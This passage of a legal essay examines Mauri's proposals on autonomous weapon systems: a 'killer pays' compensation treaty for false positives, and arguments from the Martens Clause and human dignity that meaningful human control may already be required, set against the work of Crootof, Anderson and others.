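Mauri's first solution is for courts to interpret existing duties more broadly. His model is *Kotilainen*, a 2020 case about a school shooting in which the European Court found Finland in breach of the right to life, although the gunman held his weapon legally and the authorities did not know of an immediate threat. Mauri takes this to mean that the test hardly required fault any more. That seems too strong, because the Court found that the police should have confiscated the gun. There was no such missed step in the valley.

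He does not favour this solution. It would work only against states that accept the supervision of a human rights court or similar body, and he names the United States, Israel, China and Russia among those that would escape. Judges might also reject it, and it could damage the rules by stretching them so far.

### Making the killer pay

Mauri prefers a new treaty under which states would pay for false positives even if they had done nothing unlawful. The idea comes from the law on dangerous but permitted activities. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. If the object hits another state's satellite, liability depends on fault. The difference is fair because both satellite owners chose to take part in a risky activity, but a farmer under the flight path did not, and neither did the driver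 in the valley.

He also borrows the "polluter pays" principle from environmental law. States adopted it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, and it holds that polluters should in principle bear the cost of pollution, even when their activity is lawful. "Killer pays" would apply the same reasoning to states that use AWS.

His treaty would do four things:

- preserve ordinary state responsibility wherever a state breaks the rules;
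- set out duties of prevention, or at least have states exchange good practice;
- require compensation for death, injury and damage caused by false positives;
- give victims effective access to justice, through a special body or national courts.

The last item is meant to correct a weakness of the space convention, which lets only states bring claims. States have rarely used the convention. After a Soviet satellite crashed in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada claimed, without expressly admitting liability. Victims of an AWS would face similar obstacles under current law, since individuals cannot sue a state before the International Court of Justice, and state immunity usually keeps them from suing a foreign army in their own courts.

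Mauri does not fully address one limit of the space analogy. A satellite is never supposed to hit anyone, but the proportionality rule in IHL allows for some civilian deaths. If the AWS had correctly identified a courier and killed a farmer standing beside him, the attack might have been lawful, and the farmer would not count as a false positive. His family could receive nothing, while the family of the man with the irrigation pipe received full compensation. A state would also owe more for a machine's reasonable mistake than for a pilot's identical one, which could lead it to prefer pilots even where they make more mistakes. Mauri recognises that the lack of compensation predates AWS and extends beyond them, and a treaty covering all mistaken attacks would follow more naturally from his reasoning than one limited to AWS.

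Crootof had already compared AWS to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, whose accidents led courts to develop modern tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs. She proposes "war torts", meaning serious violations of IHL for which the state is responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In his thesis, Mauri calls absolute liability of this kind an optimal solution, but he doubts that states would agree to it and thinks Crootof gives too little attention to fault and force majeure.

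Crootof treats the killing as a violation that wrongs the family, whereas Mauri holds that a false positive is not a violation and that the state pays because it created the danger. Under Mauri's proposal, no one has to prove a breach, which is a considerable advantage when the evidence is inside secret software, but the family gets no ruling that the killing was wrong. The two also want liability for different reasons. Crootof considers AWS too useful to prohibit and offers tort law as a way to live with them. Mauri uses liability to remove one argument for a ban, but holds that other arguments may succeed.

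### Payment without punishment

State compensation does not put anyone on trial. Chengeta argues that victims have a right to see offenders prosecuted, and that an apology from whoever deployed the machine is not the same as one from a person who was there. Heyns's point about deterrence also still applies, because an officer may not care much about compensation paid by the finance ministry.

Mauri replies that state liability supplements criminal law rather than replacing it. A reckless commander would still face trial. When no one is culpable, the victim's family can fairly claim compensation and the truth about what happened, but not punishment. In the English version of the article, he adds that a state could not skip its tests and budget for compensation instead, because skipping the tests would be a breach under the ordinary rules.

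This is a good answer in principle, but a government that can close a case by paying has little reason to look for a guilty officer and will be tempted to label embarrassing failures as false positives. His scheme therefore needs independent investigators with access to the weapon's records, and armies would resist that at least as strongly as they would resist paying.

Mauri concludes that narrow MHC is only one of several remedies for the accountability gap, and that the case for a human decision on each use of force "should be grounded elsewhere". The Kabul strike supports his conclusion, because people controlled the attack and it was still an honest mistake. A human decision therefore does not guarantee that anyone will answer for the result. On this view, the accountability gap is the weakest argument for narrow MHC, because better liability rules could close it while still letting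 the machine choose its targets.

Mauri's treaty does not exist, and the slow Geneva talks may never produce one. Supporters of narrow MHC can object on these grounds, but their own remedy would also need a treaty unless international law already requires a human to make the decision.

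## Does international law already require human control, and is a ban needed?

If the accountability gap does not justify requiring a human decision on each attack, the requirement needs another basis. In his 2019 thesis, Mauri looks to two principles that underlie the detailed rules, humanity in IHL and human dignity in human rights law. His argument from principle has two premises: these principles bind states as law, and they require a human being to decide on each use of force against a person. If both are true, AWS that attack people are already unlawful, however well they perform. A treaty banning them would then be "declarative, and not constitutive", because it would only put an existing prohibition in writing.

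Mauri expects lawyers to object that this is morality, not law. He compares such principles to balconies attached to the building of the law, from which people can look out at morality.

### The Martens Clause

In war, the first premise rests mainly on the Martens Clause, a compromise from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Delegates disagreed about civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The military powers wanted to be able to execute them, while smaller states, which feared being occupied, wanted them treated as combatants. The Russian delegate, Martens, proposed a deliberately vague solution. It held that where no written rule applies, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles that derive from custom, from "the laws of humanity" and from "the requirements of the public conscience". States later repeated the clause, with small changes, in the Geneva Conventions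 and in the preamble to the CCW.

On a cautious reading, the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules and stops a state from arguing that it may do whatever treaties don't mention. Practice supports this reading. Nobody has ever outlawed a weapon based on the clause alone, and many governments denied that it was binding when the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in the 1990s.

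Mauri replies that this makes much of the clause pointless. Custom binds states anyway, so the references to humanity and conscience must add something. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese thought they made it easier for new custom to form, because a strong conviction that a rule is binding could make up for thin state practice. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view in 2000. Mauri prefers the theory of another Italian lawyer, Paolo Benvenuti, that humanity and conscience always have legal force but apply directly only where treaties and custom do not regulate the matter. Their content is "universal, and at the same time historically determined", so it can develop as weapons do.

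This theory depends on a gap in the law, but Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two specialists in the law of war, argue that AWS do not create one. Mauri's own survey of the targeting rules partly supports them. His best answer is that those rules do not settle whether the attacker must be human. He borrows an explanation from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who calls human control "assumed but never stated". On this view, nobody wrote the requirement down because nobody imagined that a machine could make the decision.

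The history of landmines makes this explanation less convincing. A mine kills whoever steps on it, without anyone deciding to kill that person. Yet armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades, and the states that wanted to ban them needed a treaty, which they adopted in 1997. Mines do not select targets as an AWS does, but their long use suggests that not all states assumed a human must decide on each death.

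Mauri also argues from how the idea of humanity has expanded. In 1868, states renounced small explosive bullets because they caused worse wounds than ordinary bullets, which disabled soldiers just as well. Humanity then meant sparing people needless suffering. In the twentieth century it came to include human rights and dignity, and Mauri thinks it may now require human deliberation before each use of lethal force. This is a larger step than his history suggests, because the ban on explosive bullets concerned what happened to the victim, while the new requirement would concern who or what makes the decision.

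### Human dignity

Dignity is even harder to turn into a rule. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights proclaims all human beings "born free and equal in dignity and rights", and several later treaties mention dignity, but none defines it. Courts mostly use it to support or extend other rights. In 1978, for example, the European Court of Human Rights condemned the corporal punishment of a boy partly because it treated him as an object in the power of the authorities.

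Mauri finds that dignity often doesn't change the legal result. In *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that police diminish a person's dignity when they use force that the person's conduct has not made strictly necessary. The lack of necessity already made the force unlawful. But if an AWS used only necessary force, dignity alone would have to make an otherwise lawful killing unlawful.

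Heyns tried to give dignity this role by appealing to hope. A person facing a human attacker can hope until the last moment that the attacker will relent, but a machine will fire once its conditions are met. He compared this to the death penalty and life imprisonment without parole, which also leave a person no hope. Mauri doubts the comparison, because an execution follows a long legal process while a police officer may have a split second to decide.

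In *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Mauri (2020) acknowledges a further problem with appealing to mercy. IHL does not oblige human soldiers to spare a lawful target out of compassion. A machine that cannot show mercy therefore deprives the target of something valuable, but not of anything the law guaranteed. Mauri concludes that the argument from mercy has moral but not legal force.

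He still thinks that humanity and dignity have a common root, and he cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2001 statement that both bodies of law start from a concern for human dignity. If he is right, the same answer should hold in war and in policing. But in the thesis, Mauri admits that current appeals to dignity are "optative" (they express a wish about what the law should become) rather than "indicative" (they describe what it is).

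### The logic of algorithms and the logic of dignity

The second premise is that these principles require a human to make the decision. Mauri defends it in the last pages of the thesis, as a hypothesis for further research rather than a finding. He contrasts the logic of algorithms with the logic of law. An algorithm makes predictions by following a sequence of steps, and people judge the result by its efficiency. Law prescribes conduct to serve certain values, including dignity. A person can also ask what a rule is for.

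On the valley road, the AWS might correctly classify the driver as a courier or a civilian, and even recognise that he was surrendering. But it would not understand why it matters whether he lives, or question whether its categories suited his case. In a 2015 paper for the Geneva talks, the Holy See argued that only humans can break the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit.

Mauri calls the resulting relationship an "asymmetry in humanity". A human being still decides to kill another when a drone is used, but with an AWS the target is the only person present at the decision. Mauri quotes the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who went further and said that the only human directly identifiable as the cause of death would be the victim, whose movements had set off the machine. In the driver's case, those movements would be unloading crates at that hour.

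This description is powerful, but it leaves out the people who wrote the program and launched the weapon, even though Mauri himself describes machine autonomy as disguised rule by somebody else. No human makes a decision about this particular driver, but Mauri still has to show that dignity requires one, and that careful human decisions earlier on are not enough. His remarks about values explain why someone might think so, but they do not yet show that the law requires such a decision.

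### Would human control cost lives?

Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman, who defend the use of AWS under existing law, reject the second premise. They argue that the principle of humanity favours whichever lawful means of warfare best protects people, "irrespective of whether the means to that end is human or machine". In their view, an army that saved the family in the farmhouse by using a more accurate machine would be acting more humanely than one that insisted on a pilot.

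Mauri replies that they exploit an ambiguity, since "humanity" can mean either mankind or humane behaviour. He concedes that being human does not guarantee humane behaviour, as the example of Hitler shows. But he argues that a machine could meet every external standard of humane conduct and still miss the values behind those standards, which he thinks the law also protects.

The reply shows that the machine lacks something, but Anderson and his colleagues can agree and still deny that the law requires what the machine lacks. Mauri sided with them on police training, where he did not require the machine to understand the value of life. He needs to explain why that understanding matters for the decision to fire.

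Crootof says that people should reject "outright" any definition of meaningful human control that puts control first even if this puts soldiers and civilians in greater danger. Mauri comes closest to answering this, though indirectly, when he cites the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, who argues that the likely consequences of AWS also support a ban, so principle and consequences need not conflict. Amoroso and Tamburrini also combine both kinds of argument in *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*. According to Mauri, one consequence they fear is that there will be more wars, and larger ones.

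That might well happen, and it would matter more than a machine's accuracy in any one strike. But it is a forecast and does not answer Crootof if AWS turn out to save lives overall. Mauri intends his argument to hold even for a machine that performs better than a soldier. If the argument does hold, keeping a human in the decision will sometimes mean accepting more deaths, and he does not say how many would be too many.

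### What kind of law could human control be?

A requirement of narrow MHC would put the argument from principle into practice. As Chengeta points out, such a requirement, properly defined, is equivalent to a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Broad MHC would not rule these weapons out. A treaty requiring "human control" could therefore either ban or permit them, depending on how it defines the term.

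Mauri asks whether international law already requires narrow MHC. None of the IHL or human rights treaties he examines contains this requirement. Custom requires general practice and a belief among states that the practice is obligatory, and he finds neither. Russia told the Geneva meetings that it did not doubt the need for human control but questioned the case for any new legal document, and agreement of this sort does not create a common rule.

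He did find a few signs of movement:

- In 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights stated that machine autonomy in selecting human targets "should be subject to meaningful human control". As far as Mauri knew, no general comment on a human rights treaty had used the phrase before.
- In June 2018 the Belgian parliament voted on a proposal urging the government to support a ban.
- In September 2018 the European Parliament called for negotiations on a binding prohibition, and used the phrase three times.

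Neither the African Commission nor the European Parliament defined the phrase, and neither text is binding. The African Commission also said that new weapons should follow the established rules of international law, which weakens any claim that it was announcing a new rule.

A general principle of international law is a more promising category because it depends less on state practice. One way to find such a principle is to derive it from existing rules. Mauri rejects this method for MHC because he has just shown that the existing rules do not contain the requirement, so deriving it from them would assume the conclusion.

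Another theory treats general principles as the basic premises of the international order, such as the equality of states or the duty to keep agreements. Some scholars now add human life and dignity. Narrow MHC could qualify because it expresses a moral value, but the international community must still recognise it. Mauri includes NGOs and other civil society groups in that community, but he still finds that it does not recognise a single principle. Some members want control in order to assign blame, others want it to protect dignity, and many governments do not accept the narrow version.

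Mauri therefore treats MHC as a programmatic principle, which guides future law but does not yet bind states. Other examples are sustainable development and "polluter pays", on which he later based his compensation scheme. He concluded in 2019 that MHC should inspire a treaty prohibiting AWS that lack human control over each particular use of force. MHC could become binding as a general principle if states first agreed on what it means and why they want it.

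Mauri compares the situation to the philosopher Jacques Maritain's remark that people agree about human rights on condition that nobody asks why. Mauri wants governments to ask why. This is risky for a campaigner, since vague language may be what keeps so many governments in the talks, but a lawyer cannot enforce a principle that each state understands differently.

### From a guide to a prohibition

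In his thesis, Mauri allowed that the principle of humanity might be a sufficient legal basis for a prohibition, but only once enough states and other actors accepted that killing by algorithm violates dignity. In his 2020 article, he goes further, writing that even without a treaty, one could argue that the principles in the Martens Clause "already proscribe" autonomous killing. He also presents the Holy See, for which he had served as a delegate, as already convinced that such killing violates dignity and well placed to persuade others.

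The Holy See argues on religious grounds that a soldier must treat even an enemy as another self, because God created every person in His image, and that a machine cannot do this. Its delegation alluded to the Martens Clause in April 2018 and cited it by name that August. Mauri argues that people who do not share the theology can reach the same conclusion through Kant's philosophy or *ubuntu*, an African tradition in which people are human through their relations with others.

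This is in some tension with the thesis, where Mauri gave the lack of agreement on why human control matters as one reason it could not yet be a general principle. In the article, different reasons seem acceptable as long as they support the same prohibition. The article's approach is more realistic, since states often sign treaties for different reasons. But it does not remove the other obstacle he identified, that many states do not support the prohibition at all. Mauri concedes in the article that a shared understanding of humanity on this point does not yet seem in sight.

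The Holy See's own definition of control also leaves some room for machines. It requires that a human supervisor can at least call off a particular sortie, that the operator knows all the weapon's possible courses of action well, and that the environment is "perfectly circumscribed and known", which few battlefields are. This standard may still be slightly looser than narrow MHC, because it requires a person with a usable veto rather than one who makes each decision.

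Mauri raises two objections to his own reading of the clause. Nobody has ever banned a weapon on the basis of the clause alone, and judges may read their own preferences into a principle whose meaning changes with history. He thinks a serious discussion of the values at stake could overcome both objections. He may be right, but that would only mean the law could come to support him in the future, not that AWS are illegal now. The evidence probably allows no stronger claim than "one could argue".

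Mauri sees no contradiction between holding that AWS are already unlawful and wanting a treaty that bans them. A written ban would be more certain, and a clear text that many states had signed would influence armies more than an unwritten principle would. Governments that think AWS are still lawful could support the same treaty in order to change the law.

Mauri's 2022 book may not take the same position. In its abstract, he asks how far dignity and humanity can provide legal guidance and promises "normative solutions", but does not choose between regulation and a ban. Greppi's description of dignity as a compass for rule-makers fits the thesis's idea of a guiding principle, but it is compatible with strict regulation as well as prohibition.

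### A treaty that could help or hurt

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended new binding rules that would prohibit AWS that are designed or used to attack people, or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restrict all others. This is close to where Mauri draws the line, because his argument from principle covers only human targets. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles, for example, does not offend anyone's dignity. States could adopt such a treaty without agreeing on what dignity means.

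In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution arranging further consultations on AWS, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. On Cassese's view of the Martens Clause, such a vote might matter legally, because states' convictions can count for more than their practice. But the resolution did not declare AWS unlawful, so voting for it did not mean endorsing narrow MHC. The Holy See returned to the wider subject in May 2026 with Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical cannot bind other states, though it could influence the "public conscience" that the Martens Clause refers to.

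The deadlock in Geneva in November 2026 makes it harder to claim that the international community as a whole already recognises a prohibition. Because the CCW works by consensus, however, the deadlock does not show how many governments opposed negotiating a binding instrument.

A weak treaty could damage Mauri's legal argument more than having no treaty. On Benvenuti's theory, the principles of humanity apply directly only where neither written law nor custom regulates the matter. If states adopted a treaty that required broad meaningful human control but allowed machines to select and attack people under certain conditions, they would fill the gap that Mauri's argument relies on. For someone who thinks autonomous weapon systems may already be unlawful, the definition of human control in the experts' draft therefore matters as much as whether the draft becomes binding.
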